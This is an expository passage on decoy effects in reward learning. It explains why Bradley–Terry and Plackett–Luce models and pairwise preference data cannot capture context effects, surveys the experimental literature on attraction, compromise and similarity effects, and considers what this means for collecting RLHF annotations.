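# Designing multi-option preference queries to detect decoy effects in reward learning

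## What is a decoy effect, and what do reward models assume about choice?

A decoy effect occurs when adding a third option, the decoy, shifts people's choices between two existing options towards one of them, the target. The decoy is worse than the target but not clearly worse than the other option, the competitor. Psychologists and marketing researchers, who also call this the attraction effect or asymmetric dominance, have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly with consumer goods. It matters for AI because developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers, and the standard statistical models of those choices cannot represent it.

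Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. One answer correctly says, in a single line, to subtract 32 and multiply by five ninths. Another gives the same rule, explains where the two numbers come from and works through an example. Of 100 people who see this pair, half choose each answer. Now add a third answer that is as long as the second and has the same example, but repeats the rule instead of explaining the numbers. Readers have little reason to choose this padded answer over the good long one, though those who like worked examples might still prefer it to the short one. If 58 people now choose the good long answer, 40 the short one and 2 the padded one, adding the padded answer has gained the good long one eight supporters. These figures are hypothetical, but experimenters look for this pattern.

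### From choices to rewards

Developers use such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistical side. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people have written. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and fit a reward model to these preferences. The reward model is often a language model whose output layer is replaced with one that produces a single number for each pair of prompt and answer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot (the "policy") so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Some developers get the preferences from another language model, an AI judge, instead of people.

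Reward learning uses comparisons because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. During policy training, however, the reward model scores each answer by itself. If the other answers on the screen influenced annotators' choices, the fitting procedure has to include that influence in the scores of individual answers.

That step needs a formula to connect scores with choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r_T$ for the score of the long answer and $r_C$ for the score of the short one. The probability that an annotator prefers the long answer is

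$$P(T \succ C)=\frac{e^{r_T}}{e^{r_T}+e^{r_C}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_T-r_C)}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the long answer wins 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because the formula uses only the difference between them. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise choices therefore identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. Developers fit the model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

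For more than two options the standard extension is the Plackett–Luce model, which *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) calls the ubiquitous choice for tasks of this kind. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, present it as a sequence of choices: the chooser takes the best option from the whole set, then the best of what remains, and so on until the ranking is complete. At each step the probability of taking option $k$ from the remaining set $S$ is

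$$P(k \mid S)=\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}},$$

and the probability of a full ranking is the product of these terms. With only two options the formula turns back into Bradley–Terry.

If the padded answer has a score of 0 and all three answers are shown, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The long answer therefore ranks first with probability 66.5%, the short one with 24.5% and the padded one with 9%. The ranking long, short, padded has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 49%. Adding the padded answer to the pair lowers the long answer's probability of ranking first from 73.1% to 66.5% and the short one's from 26.9% to 24.5%, a relative drop of 9% for each. The padded answer is a poor copy of the long one and nothing like the short one, but this doesn't affect the calculation. Different scores would change the size of the drop, but both probabilities would always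 fall by the same proportion.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives, in two senses

The proportional loss follows from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the rule that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every choice set that contains both. Under Plackett–Luce, the ratio of the long answer's choice probability to the short one's is $e^{r_T}/e^{r_C}$, here 2.72, which doesn't depend on any other option. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the rule in 1959. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) shows that it is equivalent to an ordinary law of conditional probability. If IIA holds, the choice probabilities for a pair are the same as those for a triple containing that pair, once we exclude every case in which the third option won.

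IIA is also the name of a property of voting rules, so claims that use the term in different senses can seem contradictory. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) criticizes existing RLHF algorithms for relying on models that assume IIA, while *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) criticizes RLHF for violating IIA. In the simulation behind the second claim, a policy trained on synthetic preferences between two alternatives, R and B, put nearly all its probability on B, the majority's favourite. When the preference data also included a third alternative, G, the policy put nearly all its probability on R.

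Both objections can be right. The voting sense concerns the method that combines many people's preferences into one result, which can flip even if no one changes how they rank R and B. For example, a fit with one score per option pools each option's wins over all its opponents, so R can overtake B by beating G more often. The other sense, which is the one relevant to decoy effects, concerns whether a person's own preference between two options stays the same when a third is added.

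### Regularity and random utility

IIA is a demanding rule, and economists found counterexamples almost immediately. In the best-known one, half of a town's commuters prefer a taxi to any bus, and the other half prefer a bus of either colour to a taxi. The town splits 50–50 between a blue bus and a taxi. If a red bus is added, the taxi keeps its 50%, while the two buses get 25% each. The ratio of blue bus to taxi falls from 1:1 to 1:2, which violates IIA even though every commuter's tastes stay fixed. The violation comes entirely from combining people whose tastes differ.

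Random-utility models can accommodate this. In these models, each option's utility varies from one choice to the next, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility at that moment. The variation can represent one person's fluctuating mood or disagreement between people, but its distribution must not depend on which options are on offer. Because only the order of the utilities affects a choice, a random-utility model amounts to a probability distribution over rankings. Block and Marschak proved this in 1960, and Colonius (2020) calls the result classic in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) defines the model this way, so the probability of choosing an option from a set is the total probability of all the rankings that place it above everything else in the set. Plackett–Luce is one such model,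 with a particular distribution over rankings.

Every model in the family satisfies regularity, a weaker condition than IIA. Regularity means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Any ranking that puts the long answer above both the short and the padded answer also puts it above the short answer. The rankings in which the long answer is chosen from all three are therefore a subset of those in which it is chosen over the short answer in the pair, so their total probability cannot be larger.

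Plackett–Luce implies IIA. Many other random-utility models violate IIA, but all of them satisfy regularity. A violation of regularity therefore rules out every random-utility model, while a violation of IIA still leaves many available. With three options, the converse also holds, so if the choice probabilities for all three pairs and the triple satisfy regularity, some distribution over rankings reproduces them. With four or more options, random utility requires more than regularity.

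*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) replaces the standard formula with a correlated probit model, in which the utilities of similar answers can rise and fall together. It proves that pairwise preferences cannot reveal those correlations, but choices of the best of three can. The model drops the IIA assumption and handles the red-bus/blue-bus problem well. However, it cannot reproduce a long answer's choice share rising from 50% to 58% when a padded copy is added, because it is still a random-utility model, in which adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

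Some decoy effects are weaker and don't violate regularity. Suppose 12 people had chosen the padded answer, 48 the long one and 40 the short one. The long answer would then lead the short one by 6 to 5 instead of tying with it, so choices would have shifted towards the target, violating IIA. But neither answer would have been chosen by more people than it was without the padded answer, so regularity would still hold. Yang and Brandenburger note that a nested logit model, which is a mixture of Luce models, allows some of these weaker attraction effects but none that violate regularity. The distinction is easy to miss when a study reports only the target's share relative to the competitor.

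If each annotator obeys regularity, so does the average over annotators. Averaging can produce a violation of IIA even when every annotator obeys it, as the buses show, so a violation in pooled data may reflect only differences between annotators. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example in which adding a third option raises two people's average probability of choosing an existing option from 45% to 55%. This violation of regularity is consistent with the averaging result because each person's own probability also rises, from 20% to 30% for one and from 70% to 80% for the other.

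To allow for decoy effects, a model has to let the set of options influence how people choose. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) proposes one way to do this, through limited attention. In the model, people consider only some of the options, and which ones they consider may depend on the full set.

### Attraction, compromise and similarity

The decoy effect is one of three context effects that psychologists usually study together. The effects differ in where the third option lies when two attributes describe all the options. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) uses the example of two cars. One costs $25,000 and gets 35 miles per gallon, and the other costs $20,000 and gets 30, so neither is better on both attributes.

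A third car at $26,000 and 34 miles per gallon would be a decoy for the first. It costs more and uses more fuel than the $25,000 car, but it is still more fuel-efficient than the second, cheaper car. The attraction effect is the resulting shift in choices towards the $25,000 car.

Katsimpokis and colleagues' own third car costs $30,000 and does 40 miles per gallon. No other option dominates it, but it lies further along the same trade-off, which makes the $25,000 car the middle option. The tendency to favour the middle option is called the compromise effect. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Tversky and Simonson with cameras of low, medium and high price and quality. People offered the low and medium cameras split about evenly between them. When the high one was added, about a quarter chose the low camera, half the medium and a quarter the high. The ratio of medium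 to low choices doubled, which violates IIA. On these rounded figures, the medium camera's share did not increase, so regularity still holds.

Finally, suppose the third car costs $25,500 and gets 36 miles per gallon, which makes it similar to the $25,000 car and about as good. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) describes the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more choices from the option it resembles than from the other one, as in the bus example. The third car is close to the $25,000 car in both the similarity and attraction effects, but it reduces that car's share of choices when it is about as good and increases it when it is plainly worse. Similarly, adding a second long chatbot answer of equal quality should split the vote for long answers, while adding a visibly worse one may strengthen the vote for the original long answer.

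### The experiment of 1982

The attraction effect was introduced as a test of regularity. In the late 1970s, proportional loss was still a standard assumption in predicting market share, although researchers could easily point to cases where it failed. To handle these cases, some built models on the similarity hypothesis, that a new product takes disproportionately from the products it resembles. These models kept regularity, which Luce described in 1977 as the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) set out to show that adding one kind of option would violate both regularity and the similarity hypothesis.

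People already knew of exceptions to regularity, but these depended on special rules about the set. For example, a woman in a small town may refuse a hat because the shop has a second one like it, which makes her more likely to choose a different hat. Huber and colleagues wanted to find violations among ordinary products without any such rule. They saw that earlier tests might have missed these violations because Luce had restricted his theory to sets without dominated options, and many later experiments did the same. A new option that isn't dominated takes choices from the existing ones, which can hide any gain its presence brings to one of them. A dominated option takes almost no choices, so the gain becomes visible.

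Dominated options pose a further problem for Bradley–Terry scores. If the target and the competitor are equally popular and the target beats the decoy 99 times in 100, the scores imply that the competitor also beats the decoy 99 times in 100. But the decoy is meant not to be clearly worse than the competitor. A single scale cannot represent both comparisons, even when the options are only shown in pairs. A distribution over rankings can, because the target can be above the decoy in every ranking while the competitor's position varies.

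Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices in six product categories, with two attributes for each product. In one of the beer problems, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70, and the decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. Other groups saw decoys that favoured the other beer, and some of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys. The researchers predicted that the decoy would raise the target's share in particular, because if nobody picks the decoy, any random change in the other two shares raises one of them and so technically violates regularity. The target's share did rise on average, by an amount that varied with the product and the decoy's position. The test required observing choices between the same two products with and without a third, which a data set of only pairs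 cannot provide.

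## Why do pairwise comparisons hide decoy effects?

In the Fahrenheit example, let A be the good long answer, B the short one and D the padded one. Suppose a developer shows annotators every pair many times and gets the following invented results. A and B tie. A beats D 98% of the time, because the padding is obvious next to a real explanation. B beats D only 80% of the time, because some annotators will accept padding to get a worked example. Two groups of annotators could both give these results and still choose differently when they see all three answers together. In the table, one group is labelled "steady" and the other "swayed".

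| Answers shown | Steady group | Swayed group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| A, D | 98 / 2 | 98 / 2 |
| B, D | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |
| A, B, D | 49.5 / 49.5 / 1 | 58 / 40 / 2 |

Each steady annotator has a fixed ranking and always picks the highest-ranked answer on offer. The rankings occur in these proportions:

| Ranking, best first | Share of steady annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, D | 30.5% |
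| A, D, B | 19% |
| B, A, D | 48.5% |
| B, D, A | 1% |
| D, A, B | 0.5% |
| D, B, A | 0.5% |

A ranks above B for 50% of people, A above D for 98%, and B above D for 80%. A and B each rank first for 49.5% and D for 1%, so a random-utility model reproduces the whole column. The ratio of B to D rises from 4:1 in the pair to 49.5:1 in the triple, which violates IIA, but as with the buses, nobody's preferences have changed. The 19% who rank the options A, D, B choose D in the pair and A in the triple.

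In the swayed group, A rises from 50% to 58% when D joins. That breaks regularity, so no random-utility model fits.

More pairwise data will not tell the groups apart. If $n_{xy}$ is the number of times annotators chose $x$ over $y$, the probability of a particular series of answers is

$$\prod_{\{x,y\}}P(x\mid\{x,y\})^{n_{xy}}\,P(y\mid\{x,y\})^{n_{yx}}.$$

The formula has one unknown for each of the three pairs and does not include the shares for the full triple. Both groups therefore assign the same probability to any pairwise data set, however large. Choosing each new pair based on earlier answers does not help, because the answers still follow the same pairwise table. A Bayesian who knew that table exactly would learn nothing more about the triple from further pairwise comparisons.

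Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, define a choice system as a full list of choice probabilities for every set of two or more options. With three options, it has five free probabilities, one for each pair and two for the triple, so pairwise comparisons leave the triple's two undetermined. To identify an unrestricted choice system, a researcher needs data on every choice set.

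Seshadri and colleagues propose a simpler model in which each option raises or lowers the utility of every other option by a fixed amount, and the amounts add up. For ten options it needs 89 numbers, against 4,097 for an unrestricted choice system, but they prove that choices from sets of a single size, such as pairs, cannot identify even this model. In the running example's pair A–D, only the difference between D's effect on A and A's effect on D matters, so adding 0.37 to both effects still leaves A winning 98% of the time. When B is also present, the same addition raises A and D relative to B and changes the steady group's shares from 49.5/49.5/1 to about 58.4/40.4/1.2.

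If we assume random utility, pairwise results narrow down the three-option result. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) draws the possible three-option shares as points in a triangle, and the shares that fit a given set of pairs form a smaller triangle inside it. In the running example, A and B must each get between 48% and 50%, and D at most 2%. A developer could predict the three-way vote quite closely without holding it. The prediction would be right for the steady group but off by at least eight percentage points for the swayed one. A search for decoy effects has to test the random utility assumption, so it can't rely on this prediction.

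### What pairwise data can reveal

Some departures from Bradley–Terry show up in pairwise comparisons, but they do not by themselves show a decoy effect. In the running example, B ties with A but beats D less often than A does, which is impossible if all the options sit on a single scale. This pattern violates strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that if $x$ beats $y$ at least half the time, and $y$ beats $z$ at least half the time, then $x$ beats $z$ at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

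Real choices break the rule too. *Is Complexity the Problem?* cites a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Under the rule, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, but it won only 61%. Differences in taste between people are enough to explain this. A mix of fixed rankings can produce all three figures if 58% of people rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, and most of the others rank fruit snacks first.

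Another explanation is that some pairs are harder to judge. A and D have the same length and the same worked example, so a reader can easily see how they differ. B and D have little in common, and a hurried annotator may miss that D explains nothing. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference in reward by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair, and adding a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. He proves that pairwise choice probabilities cannot separate reward, attention and habit, so an even split can mean either that two answers are equally good or that one is much better but annotators missed the difference.

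Xing finds large differences in sensitivity in a data set where the right answer is known. Over 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. How steeply their choices responded to the same objective difference in closeness varied sixfold between participants. Response times carried a little information about the size of that difference, but choices carried almost none. Because the task was perceptual, the result shows that people can differ this much, but not that annotators of chatbot answers do.

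The 20% of votes for D over B are therefore ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when split votes reflect lasting differences between people and when they arise because people without a clear preference are forced to choose. It proposes repeating questions and letting annotators abstain. These changes would help explain the 20%, but they wouldn't show how votes for A change when D is shown alongside A and B.

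Pairwise comparisons can also reveal cycles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which answer 1 beats answer 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two thirds of the time. Three equal groups of annotators with the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 would produce this cycle. No single score per answer can match it, because score differences around a loop must sum to zero, while the three log-odds here sum to 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08.

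Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores fit a set of pairwise probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The running example fails this condition even though its majority preferences contain no cycle. Going from A to B to D and back to A, the log-odds are 0, 1.39 and −3.89, which sum to −2.51. Unequal margins and majority cycles are therefore the same kind of misfit, since both violate the zero-sum condition.

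Pairwise choices can even rule out random utility, though not easily. For three options, *Is Complexity the Problem?* uses a test that adds the probabilities that A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. Every random-utility model gives a total between 1 and 2, inclusive. The running example totals 1.32 and the cycle of two-thirds majorities totals exactly 2, so both pass. A person who chooses A over B and B over D 90% of the time each, but A over D only 60% of the time, has a total of 2.2 and fails. That person may still have a consistent ranking and just find A and D hard to compare. The test never adds an option to a choice set, so failing it cannot show what adding one would do.

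Language models' pairwise choices are irregular too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rejects the hypothesis that their intransitive choices are sampling noise around a single ranking, in nearly every combination of model and data set it tests. The result holds after controlling for system prompts, the order of the options and their labels. The paper treats strong stochastic transitivity as a property of all random-utility models, but the steady group above follows a random-utility model and violates it. The tests therefore reject only the models that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, including Bradley–Terry. They don't show whether adding a third option would change the language models' choices.

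A good Bradley–Terry fit on pairwise data does not rule out a decoy effect. Suppose A and B tie and each beats D 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry then fits perfectly, with no cycles or unequal margins, yet the same annotators could choose A 58% of the time, B 40% and D 2% when shown all three. A good fit may also partly reflect how a developer built the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry holds whenever winners and losers come independently from two separate sources, such as a generator of good answers and a generator of bad ones.

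### How a Bradley–Terry fit turns a tie into a lead

Unequal margins distort the fitted scores even if no annotator is subject to a context effect. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of A–B, A–D and B–D comparisons from the steady group and fits Bradley–Terry scores. With D's score fixed at 0, the best fit gives A about 2.25 and B about 1.95. The fitted model then predicts that A beats B 57.5% of the time, although they tie in the data.

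| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 50% | 57.5% |
| A beats D | 98% | 90.5% |
| B beats D | 80% | 87.5% |

The fit cannot match three win rates with two score differences, so it matches each option's total instead. A's observed win rates add up to 1.48 and B's to 1.30, and the fitted rates have the same sums. Part of A's extra wins over D therefore becomes a fitted lead over B. When every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average win rate, as the Borda count voting rule does. Dong and colleagues credit this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model, produces the same ordering when annotators' preferences differ.

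Even when annotators' preferences stay the same, the size of the error depends on how often the developer collects each pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted model matches the observed preferences as closely as it can, weighting each pair by how often it appears. If annotators compare A with B ten times as often as they see either of the other pairs, the fitted lead shrinks to 50.9%. If they compare A with B only a tenth as often, it grows to about 80%. With no A–B comparisons, it reaches 92%, because the model then infers the preference between A and B entirely from their results against D.

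The fit can also reverse a real majority. In an example from Xing, the best of three answers beats each of the others 60% of the time, while the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to spot. The fit then ranks the middle answer first and gives the best one about a 47% chance of beating it.

This distortion is easy to mistake for a decoy effect, because A's score rises above B's when a bad answer resembling A enters the data. The steady and swayed groups have the same pairwise table, so they get the same fitted model, which puts A ahead of B by 57.5 to 42.5. That split is close to the swayed group's votes for A and B when D is present (58 to 40), but only because of the numbers chosen. For the steady group, it is wrong both when A and B are compared alone and when D is added.

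Richer models can fit pairwise preferences that Bradley–Terry alone cannot. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits a pairwise preference into a Bradley–Terry part and a cyclic part, and a model with both could represent the tie between A and B alongside their unequal margins over D. It would still need another rule to predict choices among three options from those pairwise preferences.

### The cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

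Xing also looked for this kind of misfit in real votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The public data set he used has 57,477 of these contests between 64 models. He dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the contests, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest group of models that these pairs connect. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

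Xing computed the log-odds of winning for each pair, then split them into a part that a scalar reward (one score per model) can represent and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the vote-weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone produces some cyclic remainder, so he simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best Bradley–Terry fit. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one run in twenty. The observed share has a p-value of 0.008, and a likelihood-ratio test gives 0.007. On this evidence, no scalar reward generates the win rates.

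The misfit is small, however. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise (a fair coin toss carries one bit). No single loop of three models stands out. The result holds when the minimum is 50 or 200 votes per pair, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.008. It weakens when ties count as half a win for each side, with the p-value rising to 0.06, and disappears when the analysis also includes pairs with few votes.

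The options in this analysis are whole models, and the votes pool many users and prompts. If one model is good at code, another at poetry and a third at arithmetic, the mix of prompts in each pairing could create a cycle even if every voter is consistent. Xing says that pooling could produce the cyclic part and that the result is not unique evidence for his account of attention. It is even weaker evidence about decoys, because each voter saw two answers and the number of answers never varied.

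### A pair is also a choice set

A decoy effect requires a third option, so an annotator who sees only A and B cannot be influenced by a decoy D on the same screen. Developers who show only pairs avoid that source of distortion, which gives them some reason to stay with pairwise collection.

A pair does not necessarily reveal what annotators think of A and B apart from any context. Seshadri and colleagues treat a pair as one choice set among others, and their definition does not make it the neutral one. If the swayed group's preference between A and B depends on what else is there, then 50/50 is the result in one context and 58/40 in another. Neither query reproduces the reward model's task, which is to score answers one at a time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the broader point that RLHF usually observes a response under a single set of conditions, such as wording,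 timing and order of presentation. From one such observation, a developer cannot tell a genuine preference from a product of the conditions.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a separate argument against relying on pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that two-way labels can be insufficient when groups of annotators have systematically different preferences, so they propose three-way questions. This argument would hold even if nobody were subject to decoy effects.

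Some pairwise datasets come from people who saw more than two answers at once. Some developers collect rankings of several answers and then split them into pairwise comparisons, a step known as rank-breaking. Any influence of the other answers remains in the labels, but the record of which answers people saw may be lost.

Annotators may also remember earlier comparisons. Someone who has just seen A beat D easily might favor A more when it next appears against B. This is a conjecture about annotation work, but developers could test it by randomizing the order of the queries and logging it. They would then compare how often A is chosen over B by annotators who had just judged A against D and by those who had not seen D. Ordered pairwise data could reveal this effect, which the proof above excluded by assuming that each answer depends only on the pair on the screen. The difference would measure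 the influence of a remembered decoy, which could be weaker or stronger than that of a decoy shown alongside A and B.

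## When do people show decoy effects, and how large are they?

In the 1982 experiment by Huber and colleagues, decoys raised the target's share of choices by an average of 9.2 percentage points. They compared groups of students on 24 combinations of product, target and decoy position, and the target's share rose in 18 of them. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. The decoys attracted about 2% of choices.

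The effect was much smaller when Huber and colleagues followed individual students. For the 93 who repeated the task, the target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. The researchers suspected that some students had repeated their earlier choices. Annotators who judge the same two answers with and without a decoy might do the same, which would hide part of any effect.

Dan Ariely's bestseller *Predictably Irrational* (2008) reports a far larger effect, with a decoy raising a target's share from 32% to 84% in a class of business students. Most later experiments found much smaller effects, and some found that the decoy lowered the target's share.

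### Relative and absolute gains

Heath and Chatterjee (1995), in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that decoys raised the shares of higher-quality brands but typically not those of lower-quality ones. IIA failed for both kinds of target, but regularity failed only when the target was the higher-quality brand. They then ran a large experiment on two populations and found the same asymmetry in the more traditional population but the opposite asymmetry in the other.

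Chatbot answers have no price, but they take time to read. If annotators see the long Fahrenheit answer as better but slower to read, adding a poor copy of it should increase the share of annotators who choose it. Adding a poor copy of the short answer should mainly increase the short answer's share relative to the long one's, without raising it above the 50% it gets when only those two are offered. Both predictions could reverse with a different group of annotators.

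A larger meta-analysis, *Where are the context effects?*, covers 23 papers and 29,538 observations. Attraction, compromise and similarity effects all had a robust influence on relative shares, meaning how often people chose one original option compared with the other. Attraction and compromise effects had only a weak influence on absolute shares. Decoys therefore produce IIA violations much more dependably than regularity violations. A developer who checks only whether the target's share rises above its two-option level could miss many real effects. However, nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in the same way, so these averages may not apply to other arrangements.

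### Numbers, pictures and words

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect describe each product with two numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) suspected that the effect depended on this format, since real shoppers look at a television's picture instead of comparing quality ratings of 7.3 and 8.8. Across their 38 studies, the effect was significant in four of five comparisons that described the options only with numbers, two of five that added a picture or verbal description, and none of the 27 studies in which people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute. They also failed to reproduce Ariely's result.

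Some experiments changed only how the options were displayed. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of winning $30. The decoy raised the share choosing the target, the $33 gamble, from 21% to 37% when the probabilities were written as numbers, but only from 34% to 35% when they were drawn as shaded areas on a wheel.

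The test most similar to choosing between written answers described the options in words. In 1987, Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart added verbal descriptions to numerical quality ratings and found an attraction effect. Frederick and colleagues reproduced it with the same materials, but it disappeared when they removed the numbers and kept the descriptions. On this evidence, adding a padded answer in plain prose should have little effect on which of the other two answers people choose.

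Asking annotators to score each answer before choosing might bring the effect back. When Frederick and colleagues had people rate the picture quality of televisions first, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. When people gave the ratings after choosing, the share rose only to 37%, which was not a significant change. But having people estimate the probabilities before choosing did not restore the effect with the gambles.

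Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 gave reliable effects, significantly fewer than they expected from the statistical power of their studies. According to Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, the effect appeared in 24% of the 37 numerical scenarios (about nine) and 4% of the 54 that used words or pictures (about two). The 4% rate is close to what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% significance threshold.

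In 2014, Huber, Payne and Puto replied to the critics by setting out conditions that the effect needs. People must notice that the target is better than the decoy, and they must see the decoy as inferior rather than as a rival to the target. The decoy may also have little influence on people who already strongly prefer either the target or the competitor. Unmet conditions could explain some of the failures to find the effect. In Frederick and colleagues' hotel-room study, for example, 13% of people chose the supposed decoy, so many of them evidently didn't find it inferior. But almost nobody chose the decoy gamble when a wheel showed its probability, and almost nobody chose the mouldy and bruised fruit in another study. The targets still gained nothing in either case.

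Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, found that pictures can produce the attraction effect if they show quantities. People can see that one bottle is twice the size of another, but they can't compare colours this way. In the first experiment, about 1,500 people imagined buying olive oil from photographs of a large, expensive bottle and a small, cheap one. The decoy was the same size and price as one of these bottles, the target, but contained less oil. Other experiments used qualitative attributes, such as a logo's typeface. The decoy logo had the target's typeface but badly spaced letters.

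| Options | How people judged them | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions (Frederick and colleagues) | Numerical quality rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions (Frederick and colleagues) | Picture quality in a photograph | 53% | 35% |
| Grape drink (Frederick and colleagues) | Taste | 53% | 39% |
| Large oil bottle (Brendl and colleagues) | Visible size and contents | 42.5% | 69.9% |
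| Small oil bottle (Brendl and colleagues) | Visible size and contents | 57.5% | 80.1% |
| Scarf fabrics (Brendl and colleagues) | Colour and pattern | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Logos (Brendl and colleagues) | Typeface and spacing | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Arrow signs (Brendl and colleagues) | Colour and shape | 40.3% | 31.5% |

Brendl and colleagues left out people who chose the decoy, which slightly inflates the target's share. Only 24 people chose the decoy in the oil experiment. Even if all of them had seen the large decoy, the large bottle's share would still have been about 67%, well above its share in the pair, so the result violates regularity.

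When the decoy was qualitatively worse, the target lost about nine points, a decline researchers call a repulsion effect. Frederick and colleagues' two declines in the table were only marginally significant, and the one for televisions did not recur in a replication with about 4,000 web users. Brendl and colleagues' three declines came from much larger samples. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people may group the target and the decoy together, so that the decoy's faults count against both. The scarf result is the least secure because the researchers excluded 577 people who preferred the decoy to the target when they saw only those two, and some of those who remained may still have considered the decoy a reasonable alternative.

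Annotators can see an answer's length or number of steps at a glance, but they can't gauge its clarity or tone that way. An answer that resembles the target but stops after three of the target's five steps is therefore a more promising decoy than the padded Fahrenheit answer, which has no such visible shortfall. By analogy with the logos, the padded answer could make long answers in general look padded and lead annotators to choose the short one, the opposite of the effect assumed in the hypothetical figures.

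### Order and layout on the screen

Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, varied several features of the display in one experiment on choosing apartments. They found a robust attraction effect across the conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether numbers or graphs described them, but not on the layout. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data, which limits selective reporting.

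The registered report's result for layout weakens one reason to expect no effect in annotation, where chatbot answers appear as separate blocks. Cataldo and Cohen had reported in 2019 that the effect appeared when a display lined up the same attribute for every option, and disappeared when it presented each option as a separate block. However, the apartments in the registered report still had two clearly labelled attributes, which an answer in prose doesn't have.

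The order of the options can even reverse the effect. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis of an earlier perceptual experiment that showed three options side by side. Three of the six orders gave a strong attraction effect. The two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy gave a strong repulsion effect, and the remaining order gave little or no effect. *Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction Effect* also reports a mixture of the two effects and attributes it to a malleable comparison process. However, Brendl and colleagues found an attraction effect when they put the competing bottle between the target and its decoy. People's preferences may be less sensitive to position than their judgments of size.

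If order affects annotators in the same way, an average over randomly ordered answers could show no effect even though individual orders produce large ones. Long answers could make this more likely, because annotators who have to scroll will find it easier to compare adjacent answers.

### Familiar options and real purchases

Many researchers think context effects arise because people facing unfamiliar choices have to work out their preferences on the spot. Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested whether experience removes these effects. They offered online workers small counting jobs that differed in the number of screens and the number of shapes on each. A worker might choose between three screens of 16 shapes and four screens of 12. In some parts of the experiment, workers then had to do the job they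 chose, and their pay depended on accuracy.

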